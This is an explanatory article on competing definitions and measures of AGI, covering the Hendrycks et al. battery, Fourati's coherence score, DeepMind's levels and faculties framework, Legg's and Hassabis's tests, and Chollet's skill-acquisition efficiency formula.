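Newer scores are lacking partly because nobody can just run the battery on a computer. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as a collection of tasks that a person can check by hand, with help from the best benchmarks available at the time. Some would take an afternoon. For example, the tester may show the system a whole *Star Wars* film and ask for a number that the film never gives, to see whether the system admits this.

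Hendrycks and colleagues chose this design because datasets usually fail to cover the whole ability they are supposed to test. A system might reach 85% on PIQA and still not know that a glass bottle will break on a concrete floor. They therefore usually treat success on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient. If PIQA becomes saturated, an evaluator can switch to a harder test of common sense without changing the definition of AGI. They don't apply this principle consistently in the appendices, where they treat several results, such as a 5 in biology, as sufficient once the system has passed the checks for memorisation.

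This flexibility means that two graders can disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and expect people to publish their own estimates for readers to judge. That works for a research tool, but it would not settle a bet. If one grader gave a system 100% and another gave it 98% because its speech sounded robotic, the two sides would need a referee, which an operational definition is supposed to make unnecessary. Aguilera Briones adds that the definition leaves open whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when prompted.

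The standard for full marks is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Full marks on the matrices require reaching the 90th percentile, so about nine in ten people would lose points there. Full marks in mathematics require competition-level algebra and multivariate calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the battery, and that a college degree would not be enough. A system could therefore fall short of 100% and still match most graduates on every test. Many of the questions are also specific to the English language or American culture.

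### Capability contortions

GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, yet it can work with a company's files for hours. Hendrycks and colleagues explain this as a *capability contortion*, in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, developers put entire collections of documents into a large context window, so models use working memory in place of long-term storage. Developers also connect models to search engines, so models can look up facts instead of remembering them.

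"A Definition of AGI" argues that using long contexts and search to make up for missing memory creates a "brittle illusion of general capability". A long context takes a lot of computation to process, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that build up weeks of material. Search can find a fact in a database, but it does not give the system a memory of its own experience. The battery therefore bars external tools from the tests of memory and several other tests, though a system may use search for questions about current affairs.

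The boundary between an ability and a workaround is hard to draw. Many models write out a *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps before an answer. This uses a strength in writing to support weaker reasoning, which fits the description of a contortion, yet the battery allows it. GPT-5 was tested in its "Auto" mode, which automatically determines when the model reasons at length. A defender could distinguish a chain of thought, which comes from the model itself, from a search engine, which brings in outside information. This distinction wouldn't settle whether a model may use a file of notes it wrote for itself in an earlier session. Those notes also come from the model, and the rule against external tools leaves unclear whether they are allowed.

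Krakauer objects to the ban on tools itself, comparing it to testing a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. People owe most of their distinctive mental achievements to tools such as writing, mathematical notation and libraries, and he argues that tests should measure the person or model together with its tools.

The ban could also exclude a mind that works differently from a human one. A system might record everything it learns in an external archive and retrieve any of it in a fraction of a second. After a year in an office, it would remember every client and decision, and its colleagues would rely on it. With the archive switched off, it would score zero for memory storage and could never exceed 90% overall. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that their argument concerns workarounds that break down over days or weeks, and that this archive does not. In that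 case, the test should measure whether the system remembers, regardless of where the memory is stored.

A score of 100% would be strong evidence of general ability, whatever one thinks of these cases. A lower score is harder to interpret because it could reflect either a missing ability or an unusual design.

### Combining ten scores into one

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the ten abilities equally is a choice. In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts other abilities, which might justify giving it more points, but they kept the weights equal because the same may not hold for AI. The weights make a large difference to the total. If memory storage were worth 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted double, it would score 66%.

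The method of averaging matters even more. As percentages of full marks, GPT-5's ten scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their arithmetic mean is 57%, but their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is 0% because one of the scores is 0.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean is too generous because it lets excellence in one ability make up for total failure in another. In people, abilities depend on each other, as reasoning does on working memory, so a severe weakness in one limits the rest. Fourati uses a family of averages in which a number, *p*, controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. For ten scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, the average is:

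AGI(*p*) = [ (*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10 ]^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. When *p* is 0.5, the formula takes the square root of each score, averages the roots and squares the result, which gives GPT-5 about 49%. As *p* approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. Fourati does not choose a single value of *p*. The final score is the average height of the curve between −1 and 1:

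Coherence score = ½ × ∫ AGI(*p*) d*p*, from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1

| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published total. The 16% in the middle of GPT-5's row is a geometric mean, which would be 0 if Fourati didn't replace every zero score with one millionth to keep the formula from breaking down. With the published scores written as fractions of 1, this method gives about 15%. A floor of one billionth would give about 8%, so the result depends on the choice of floor as well as on GPT-5's abilities.

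The coherence score is also very sensitive to small gains above zero. Fourati simulates a model identical to GPT-5 except that it earns three of the ten points for memory storage. Its ordinary total would rise from 57% to 60%, while its coherence score would rise from 24% to about 54%. Even a tenth of a point for memory would raise the coherence score to about 36%. Fourati sees such jumps as a sign that small improvements in the weakest ability can matter a great deal. But a grader's decision about one borderline memory test could also change the score more than years of progress in mathematics.

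As outside support, Fourati notes that 24% is close to the roughly 18% that one version of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence, because equal percentages on different tests do not represent equal ability.

Fourati also applied the method to 17 ordinary benchmarks, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first with a coherence score of 67%. Its arithmetic mean was 72%, so the penalty was small. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had an arithmetic mean of 58% but a harmonic mean of only 11%, largely because it scored 1% on MathArena Apex, a set of extremely hard contest problems. Most educated adults would also fail nearly all of those problems. A method that penalizes the lowest score so heavily makes sense only if every test measures something a general intelligence needs, and Fourati agrees that the result is only as good as the set of tests.

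The choice of average affects what a partial score such as 57% means, but not which systems count as AGI under the 2025 definition. Readers may take a partial score as the distance covered on the way to AGI. With any weights above zero and any average in Fourati's family, a system earns 100% only if it has full marks in all ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total alone, because a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would be severely limited. They recommend also publishing the system's *cognitive profile*, meaning its score for each ability. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also chose to report a profile when they proposed their own list of ten mental faculties in 2026.

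### A general factor in AI test results

Psychologists use "general intelligence" more narrowly than people debating AGI do. They mean the tendency of scores on different tests to rise and fall together, whatever their level. Krakauer looked for this pattern in AI by treating models as if they were people taking a set of tests. He collected published results on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025.

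Eight of the benchmarks had enough results in common to compare, and all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, averaging 0.82. Krakauer then found that a single factor could explain 90% of the variation among the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. In human tests, the figure is typically 40% to 60%.

Much of this arises because later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything. Any two benchmarks will therefore correlate across several years of releases, just as height and vocabulary correlate among children of different ages. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the single factor still explained 77%.

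He also found signs that the factor was weakening. It explained 92% of the variation on the five benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the change to companies beginning to specialise after following the same approach of building larger models and using more data. Each group contained only seven models, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

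A steeper fall, to 64%, comes from four benchmarks and the first models to reason at length before answering. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cites this result, which rests on only four models. Krakauer suggests that a second factor may have emerged, separating models that reason through hard problems from those that mainly recall what they have learned, but the data were too limited to confirm this statistically.

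A general factor, however strong, describes how scores go together and does not identify a mechanism inside the model, as *When benchmark inferences do not compose* points out. Similar training data could produce the same correlations as a shared ability to reason. Krakauer describes an earlier study by the psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in which one factor explained about 66% of the variation in 591 models' scores on 12 tests. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the models showed general *achievement*, meaning knowledge and skills already acquired, and found little evidence of the ability to solve new problems.

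The eight benchmarks Krakauer compared also cover a narrower range than the ten abilities in the 2025 definition. They test knowledge, language, reasoning, mathematics and programming, but not hearing, reaction time or memory from one session to the next. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage, so close agreement among those benchmarks is weak evidence about the abilities they leave out.

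## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI and the comparison with human percentiles

The 2025 battery has one pass mark, the performance of a well-educated adult. In 2023, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind had proposed a scale with several levels, most defined by the share of people a system outperforms. Their paper, *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine earlier definitions and concluded that one scale could accommodate many of them. Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI two decades before, was a co-author.

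### Performance and generality

The scale has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level. The table shows the levels with some of the examples that Morris and colleagues gave in 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, which passes online tasks to human workers |
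| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
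| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

Levels 2 to 4 compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. To be Competent at writing English, for example, a system has to do at least as well as the median person who is literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI could be Superhuman at a few of them.

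The ratings in the table are out of date. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the best language models to be Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, which made them "Emerging AGI" overall. Two years later, GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics in the test battery of Hendrycks and colleagues.

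*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) also described the systems of about 2024 as Emerging. It proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the DeepMind scale classifies systems only as "narrow" or "general". A system that could do everything in medicine and law but nothing else would fit neither category well.

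### Six principles and a separate scale for autonomy

Morris and colleagues drew six principles from the definitions they reviewed:

- *Capabilities, not processes.* An AGI need not think as people do or be conscious.
- *Generality and performance.* A system that attempts everything but often gets it wrong does not qualify, and neither does a brilliant specialist.
- *Cognitive and metacognitive tasks.* Metacognitive tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Physical tasks are optional, so this scale has no equivalent of the model car in Barnett's Metaculus question.
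- *Potential, not deployment.* A system qualifies once it has demonstrated the ability, even if laws or safety concerns keep it off the market. Many economic definitions fail this principle because they wait for the machine to replace workers.
- *Ecological validity.* Tests should use tasks that people value in real life, even when these are harder to score automatically.
- *A path, not a single endpoint.* The model here is the set of levels that engineers use for self-driving cars.

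A separate scale describes how much control people hand over to AI. It starts with no AI, then moves through AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert, and ends with AI as an agent that works alone. A translation app is a tool, a language model that summarises documents on request is a consultant, and a chess program that trains a player is a collaborator. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people still decide how much to allow. For example, a teacher may ban AI from a classroom however capable it is.

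How people use a system can also lower its performance. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because it made better pictures than most people can draw. In ordinary use it might be only Competent, because most users could not write the prompts that produced its best work. Some users bought prompts from specialists.

### One system on four levels

Morris and colleagues did not build a test, and they left open which tasks one should include, what share of them a system must pass, and whether any should be compulsory. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. But they describe the levels in terms of "most" tasks, which could mean barely more than half.

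These choices can greatly affect a system's rating. For example, researchers could test a hypothetical system on five tasks and compare it first with adults who have the relevant skill, then with all adults.

| Task | Adults with the skill | Percentile among them | Percentile among all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formal letter | 50% | 92 | 96 |
| Translate a Spanish article | 10% | 91 | 99.1 |
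| Program a small website | 10% | 95 | 99.5 |
| Prepare a company's tax return | 2% | 60 | 99.2 |
| Learn an unfamiliar card game | 100% | 30 | 30 |

The last column assumes that the system does better than everyone who lacks the skill. For the tax return, it beats the 98% of adults who cannot do the task and 60% of the other 2%, or 99.2% of all adults. Its overall level then depends on how many tasks it must pass and which group it is compared with.

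| Tasks that must reach the level | Compared with skilled adults | Compared with all adults |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | Expert | Exceptional |
| 4 of 5 | Competent | Expert |
| 5 of 5 | Emerging | Emerging |

The system is the same in all of these cells. A comparison with all adults is especially generous when the skill is rare. A system that did worse than 90% of the people who can prepare the tax return would still beat 98.2% of all adults, which is enough for the Expert level.

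The card game tests whether the system can learn a new skill. Morris and colleagues call this ability essential to generality, because developers can't prepare a system in advance for every possible use. If a test required it, this system would be rated Emerging in every cell of the table, however well it did on the other four tasks. Their scale could therefore reflect the critics' view of intelligence, but only if the test's designers include this requirement.

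"Levels of AGI" also calls for a test that keeps growing as testers add new tasks. To show that a system is not an AGI at a given level, a tester only has to find things that people can typically do and the system cannot. A judgment that the system has reached that level is always provisional, although at some point the remaining failures would be too unusual to matter in practice.

### The 2026 framework of ten faculties

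In March 2026, DeepMind filled some of these gaps with a list of mental abilities and a procedure for comparing AI systems with people. Burnell and colleagues, again including Morris and Legg, divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones.

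Learning is scored as a separate faculty. It covers six abilities: forming concepts, noticing which events go together, learning from rewards and penalties, learning by watching others, improving through practice, and picking up languages, including programming languages. Burnell and colleagues count it as a failure of learning if a system never takes in a new fact, and as a failure of memory if it takes the fact in and later loses it. They note that many current systems learn only during training or within a single session, and they think a robust system should keep learning and retain the results.

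Researchers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. An independent party should audit the tasks, and their format should vary, because people and AI systems can both do well or badly on one format for reasons unrelated to the faculty being tested. The researchers then give the same tasks to a large sample of people and calculate what percentage of them the system outperforms in each faculty. If it reasons better than 640 people out of 1,000, it is at the 64th percentile for reasoning.

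The people in the sample should be demographically representative adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly equivalent to an American high-school diploma. The 2023 levels used skilled adults instead. The representative sample suits a broad faculty such as attention, for which there is no obvious group of trained people, but it sets a lower standard wherever training matters.

People and systems must also work under the same conditions, with the same instructions, examples and tools. If people get ten rounds to learn a game, the system should get ten too. The learning score then comes close to measuring how efficiently the system learns, though it leaves out what the system learned in training.

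Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, including built-in tools, whereas the 2025 battery bars external tools from many of its tests. They prefer this because developers often do not disclose how the parts work and because users deal with the whole product. But a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its *harness*, the software around it that controls what information it receives and retains and which tools it may use. A search engine would also turn a test of memory for historical events into a test of searching. Burnell and colleagues leave such cases to be decided test by test.

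The framework has no score at which a system becomes an AGI. Burnell and colleagues say that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence, however strong it is in the others. They describe a system that scores above the median in all ten faculties as able to match at least half of the sample, but the half it beats may be made up of different people in each faculty.

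Most people would fall short of that profile. If scores in the ten faculties were normally distributed and independent, about one person in 1,000 would be above the median in all of them. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5, the proportion would be one in 11.

Nobody could apply the whole framework when it appeared, because good tests were missing for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues announced that Google had therefore opened a public competition on Kaggle, a data science contest website, to design tests for five abilities.

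### Legg's minimal AGI

In a DeepMind podcast summarised in StationLM's *Google DeepMind*, Legg defined "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the mental tasks most people can do. He places "full AGI" above it, covering the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. Superintelligence comes after full AGI.

Minimal AGI differs from the Competent level of 2023. A Competent AGI must match the median *skilled* adult, so on tax returns it is compared with people who can prepare them. A minimal AGI would not have to prepare a company's tax return, because most people cannot. But it would need to cover typical tasks more completely than a Competent AGI, because doing "most" of them would not be enough.

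According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, Legg would test for minimal AGI in two steps. The system would first have to pass a comprehensive set of typical human tasks. Teams of people with full access to the system would then spend months searching for weak points, and it would qualify if they found none. The second step makes the test much harder to train for than a fixed benchmark, because developers cannot know where the teams will look.

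Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expected full AGI three to six years after that. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) that he still gave the 50% estimate in September 2026 and rejected claims that AGI had already arrived.

On 24 November 2026, DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark directly relevant to this forecast. It checks whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time, rather than just once. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), a Swedish report, says that the best models solved nearly every type of task at least once, but none of the 18 models tested answered every repetition and variation correctly.

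A perfect record is a strict requirement. A system that is right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of answering 100 questions in a row correctly, and people make slips on easy questions too. The result shows that current models are still unreliable at things most people can do, but it doesn't show whether they are less reliable than people. Legg's teams would also have to decide whether an occasional slip counts as a weak point.

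### Hassabis's 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder at DeepMind, sets a higher standard. He reserves "AGI" for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is close to what Legg calls full AGI. In the second half of 2026 he expected it within two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Legg's 50% and Hassabis's two to three years are therefore forecasts of different things.

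At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis proposed testing whether a language model trained only on what people knew in 1911 could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The cutoff is meant to rule out contamination by keeping the theory out of the training data. The data would still include an idea that the theory builds on, because in 1907 Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration have equivalent effects.

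In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, 张 (2026) describes related experiments by several teams. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He then told it about observations that had puzzled physicists, and about Einstein's thought experiment of a person in a lift. When asked how light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most of its answers failed, imitating the style of old physics books.

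Another team, including the computer scientist Nick Levine, used 1930 as its cutoff and found that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because wrong dates and scanning errors had let later material into the data. In a test of general relativity, a single misdated page about curved spacetime could ruin the result. Experimenters can also give away the answer, as Hla partly did by supplying the lift.

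In *LLMs can't jump*, DeepMind researcher Zahavy (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect failure. He distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction extracts a rule from many cases, and abduction invents a hypothesis to explain a puzzling observation. He accepts that a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of general relativity from Einstein's premises. But there was too little data to find those premises by induction, and he argues that language models have no mechanism for abduction.

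Results since January have weakened this argument. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, whom 张 quotes, called the result a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced small new abstractions, though it still drew on ideas already in the literature. The historical models' failures are also weak evidence about the best current systems, because independent researchers built those models and far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use to train a model.

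Deriving general relativity would be impressive evidence of scientific creativity but little evidence of breadth, because a system that did it might still make mistakes on Humanity's First Exam. Failure would be even harder to interpret, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find the theory.

### Whether the standard has fallen

In 2023 Legg wrote that AGI was not far off, and defined it as performing better than a typical human on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Marcus replied that this lowered the standard. The year before, Marcus had proposed that AGI should be "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", and he says this was uncontroversial when he discussed it with Legg. Ordinary people without training could not do two of the five tasks in a bet he offered Elon Musk at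 the time.

Marcus compares AGI to a calculator. People are bad at multiplying long numbers, but nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better at it than the average person. He argues that an AGI should likewise do what people ask, and recognize and decline what it cannot do.

Legg had already touched on this disagreement in his original comments, writing that if some people now wanted a standard most humans would fail, that only showed how much progress AI had made. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, develops the point. If AGI must be able to do anything any human can do on a computer, it needs genius in every field, because those humans include people like Einstein. The definition sounds like a description of ordinary human ability, but no single person meets it.

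The record only partly supports Marcus. Morris and colleagues trace the phrase about what people can "typically do" to Legg's earlier work, so the ordinary adult was not a new standard in 2023. Legg co-wrote their paper, so this evidence is not fully independent. His 2023 wording was also slightly stricter than the older phrase, because it required better than typical performance. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus repeats the complaint that people keep redefining AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* makes the opposite complaint, that the standard rises whenever AI improves.

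A percentile ranks a system against people, so a system can rank high on a task that people do badly and still make many errors. If the median accountant makes a serious mistake in one tax return out of 20, a system that does equally well is at the 50th percentile and makes serious mistakes in 5,000 of every 100,000 returns. A defender of the human comparison can answer that this is what human-level ability means, and that a buyer who needs a lower error rate should specify one separately.

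## Chollet's argument that intelligence is learning efficiency, not skill

DeepMind's levels rank a system by how well it performs, regardless of how much data or engineering it took to get there. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, creator of the neural network library Keras, argued that measuring performance alone leaves out what makes a mind intelligent. He wanted to score systems on how efficiently they learn. Much of the later criticism of threshold definitions draws on his paper.

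### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers can "buy" any level of skill at a fixed task, by building in knowledge of the task (priors) or by supplying enough training data (experience).
2. A skill score therefore doesn't reveal how much of the performance comes from the system's own ability to generalize.
3. Intelligence lies in the process of acquiring new skills, not in the skills already acquired.
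4. Conclusion: a measure of intelligence has to control for priors and experience.

Chollet's main example is chess. In the 1970s AI researchers expected that a program would need planning, perception and several kinds of learning to play chess well, because people use all of these. They hoped that building such a program would teach them about general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of positions and rating them with rules that its developers had tuned for chess. Deep Blue could not have learned draughts. A machine can therefore play chess well without the general intelligence that lets people learn the game.

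People reasonably treat a strong chess player as intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, and nobody can play a billion practice games, so a person who plays well must have learned efficiently and could probably learn other things too. This inference fails for a program, which may owe its skill to its programmers' intelligence or to more practice than any person could get.

Training data can increase a program's skill, just as hand-written rules can. A program could store the best move for a vast number of positions in a video game and, in a new position, copy the move from the closest stored one. With enough entries it could beat every human player, and its developers could always raise its score by adding more, but it would be no better at coping with anything unlike the stored positions. In a later analogy, reported by The Decoder, Chollet compares skill to travelling on existing roads,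 and intelligence to building new roads to places that nobody has reached.

Few people dispute the first two premises, but someone can accept that enough training data or built-in knowledge can produce skill and still reject the third, because they think a sufficiently skilled system is intelligent. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) takes this view. It describes a language model with fixed parameters that correctly answers every problem of a certain kind, and it counts the model as intelligent in that domain even though the model cannot learn. On this view, learning efficiency is a dimension of intelligence separate from skill, and a system can be strong in one and weak in the other.

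### Degrees of generalization

If intelligence is the ability to handle new things, a measure of it has to specify how new those things are. Chollet distinguishes four degrees of generalization.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only situations that its developers have fully specified | A noughts-and-crosses program that works through every possible game |
| Local ("robustness") | New cases of a familiar task | A program that tells cats from dogs in photographs it has never seen |
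| Broad ("flexibility") | Unforeseen situations across a wide category of related tasks | A household robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Human beings |

Chollet uses "generality" to mean extreme generalization across the range of tasks people can encounter. Most benchmarks instead test local generalization, because their questions come from the same kind of source as the training data.

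He also distinguishes between situations that are new to a system and those that are new to its developers. A chess program often faces positions it has never encountered, but its developers knew it would play chess and prepared it for that. Chollet therefore prefers tests of *developer-aware generalization*, in which neither the system nor its developers have seen the task before. Hiding the exact questions, as the private test sets discussed earlier do, is not enough, because developers can still prepare a system if they know what kind of questions it will face.

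### The formal definition

Chollet defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, meaning how much new skill a system gains for the priors and experience it uses. His formula measures priors and experience in bits, using algorithmic information theory. In this branch of mathematics, the *algorithmic complexity* of something, written *H*, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million zeros have very low complexity because a one-line program can print them, but a million random digits need a program nearly as long as the digits themselves.

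*H*(*a* | *b*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *a* when given *b*. For example, a program that produces the second edition of a textbook can be much shorter if it is given the first edition, because it needs to contain only the changes. The difference between *H*(*a*) and *H*(*a* | *b*) is the amount of information that *b* contains about *a*.

The formula, in slightly simplified notation, is:

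Intelligence = average over tasks *T* of { *w* × *θ* × Σ over *C* [ Pr(*C*) × GD / (P + E) ] }

Its terms are:

- *Scope of tasks.* The average covers a chosen set of tasks. For each one, *θ* is the level of skill that the system has to reach, and *w* is the value that the evaluator places on that skill.
- *Curriculum (C).* This is one possible course of training that brings the system up to *θ*, and Pr(*C*) is the probability of that course.
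- *Generalization difficulty (GD).* Take the shortest program that reaches *θ* in the final test, called the solution, and the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training material. GD is *H*(solution | training program) divided by *H*(solution). It is close to 0 if a program that fits the training material will also do well in the test, and close to 1 if fitting the training material is almost no help.
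- *Priors (P).* This is the share of the solution that the system already contains at the start: [*H*(solution) − *H*(solution | initial system)] / *H*(solution).
- *Experience (E).* At each step of training, count the information about the solution that the new data contains and the system still lacks. E is the total for all steps, divided by *H*(solution).

This definition of experience excludes irrelevant data. A repeated example counts as additional experience only if the system didn't absorb all of it the first time.

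Suppose two systems, Finch and Mammoth, learn to sort parcels by a new company's rules. Both reach 90% accuracy. The shortest program that achieves this is 1,000 bits long, and both systems start with 400 of those bits. Finch sees three examples and learns 200 new bits from each. Mammoth sees a million examples. Each contains, on average, 100 bits that Mammoth still lacks, but it retains only a tiny fraction of those bits.

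| | Finch | Mammoth |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Examples | 3 | 1,000,000 |
| Priors (P) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Experience (E) | 3 × 200 / 1,000 = 0.6 | 1,000,000 × 100 / 1,000 = 100,000 |
| Generalization difficulty (GD) | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.8 | 0.0000005 |

The two systems also differ in generalization difficulty. The simplest program that fits Finch's three parcels lacks 800 of the 1,000 bits. Mammoth's million parcels include nearly every kind that will arrive, so the simplest program that fits them lacks only 50. Finch and Mammoth would tie on an ordinary benchmark, but Finch scores about 1.6 million times as high on Chollet's measure.

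The example also shows why the formula averages over a scope of tasks. Suppose the developers wrote all the sorting rules into a third program. Its priors would be 1 and its experience 0, so with Finch's three examples as the curriculum it would also score 0.8. This task alone therefore cannot distinguish a perfect learner from a program that was given the rules. To distinguish them, the scope must include tasks the developers did not foresee.

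### Core knowledge and the comparison with people

To compare a person with a machine fairly, a tester needs to know what each brings to the task. Chollet's solution is to build tests that require only *core knowledge*, the small stock of ideas that people have at birth or develop very early in life. The term comes from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. Chollet lists four kinds:

- *Objects and basic physics*: things hold together, continue to exist when out of sight, and affect one another by contact.
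- *Agents and goals*: some things act on purpose and take sensible routes to what they want.
- *Numbers*: small quantities can be counted, compared, added and subtracted.
- *Geometry and topology*: shapes can be symmetrical, connected, or inside one another.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* points out that a test written in English would disadvantage people who don't know the language and AIs without extensive training on text. A puzzle about coloured shapes that uses only core knowledge gives people and AIs a more equal start, but it cannot ensure an equal one, since an AI may have trained on thousands of similar puzzles. Psychologists are also still working out what core knowledge contains.

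Chollet uses people as the reference point because the human mind is the only known example of general intelligence and because, in his view, no learner is good at everything. For example, people are close to optimal at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route, although the two problems are mathematically similar. People presumably evolved a feel for short routes because they had to walk them. Human intelligence is therefore general only within a certain range of tasks, and Chollet argues that tests should cover that range.

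Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had proposed an absolute scale instead. They add up an agent's success at reaching goals in every environment a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. Each ten bits added to the length of an environment's shortest description cuts its weight to about a thousandth. The scale has no human bias, but most of its environments are nothing like the world in which people would use an AI. It also measures success rather than learning efficiency.

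Chollet's formula measures degrees of intelligence but doesn't set a point at which a system becomes an AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded to run tests based on his ideas, has set one. Its report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines an AGI as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This definition also sets a threshold, but for learning instead of performance. The definition on the foundation's website is looser, requiring only that a system match the learning efficiency of humans. A system that learned chemistry twice as fast as people and music half as fast might meet the website's definition but would fail the report's.

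### Whether anyone can calculate the score

GD, P and E all depend on algorithmic complexity, which no computer program can calculate for every case. A program that produces a given text shows that the text's complexity is at most the program's length, but there is no general way to prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. Gurevich (2024) adds in *On a measure of intelligence* that no computable method can even guarantee an answer within a fixed margin of error.

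The result also depends on the programming language. Changing the language can add a constant to every program length. Theorists usually ignore this constant because it matters little for very long programs, but it can greatly change a ratio of lengths. Gurevich gives an example in which the training program leaves 1 bit of a 100-bit solution to find, so the generalization difficulty is 1/100. In a language that adds a million bits to both lengths, the same task has a difficulty of 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is close to the maximum of 1.

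Gurevich concedes that evaluators could agree on one language that has very little knowledge built in. Chollet expected evaluators to use a computable approximation, and *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) reports that approximations have improved and become less sensitive to the choice of language. Some conclusions don't require exact complexity values. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), which proposes a different complexity-based measure, proves how fast that measure grows for certain systems without calculating the complexity of any particular text. Evaluators could use such a proof to establish a general pattern, but not to score two real AI systems.

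The ARC Prize Foundation uses program length in practice to check whether two of its puzzle games are too similar. They probably are if a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. The designers can use the best programs they can write for this check, and don't need the shortest possible ones.

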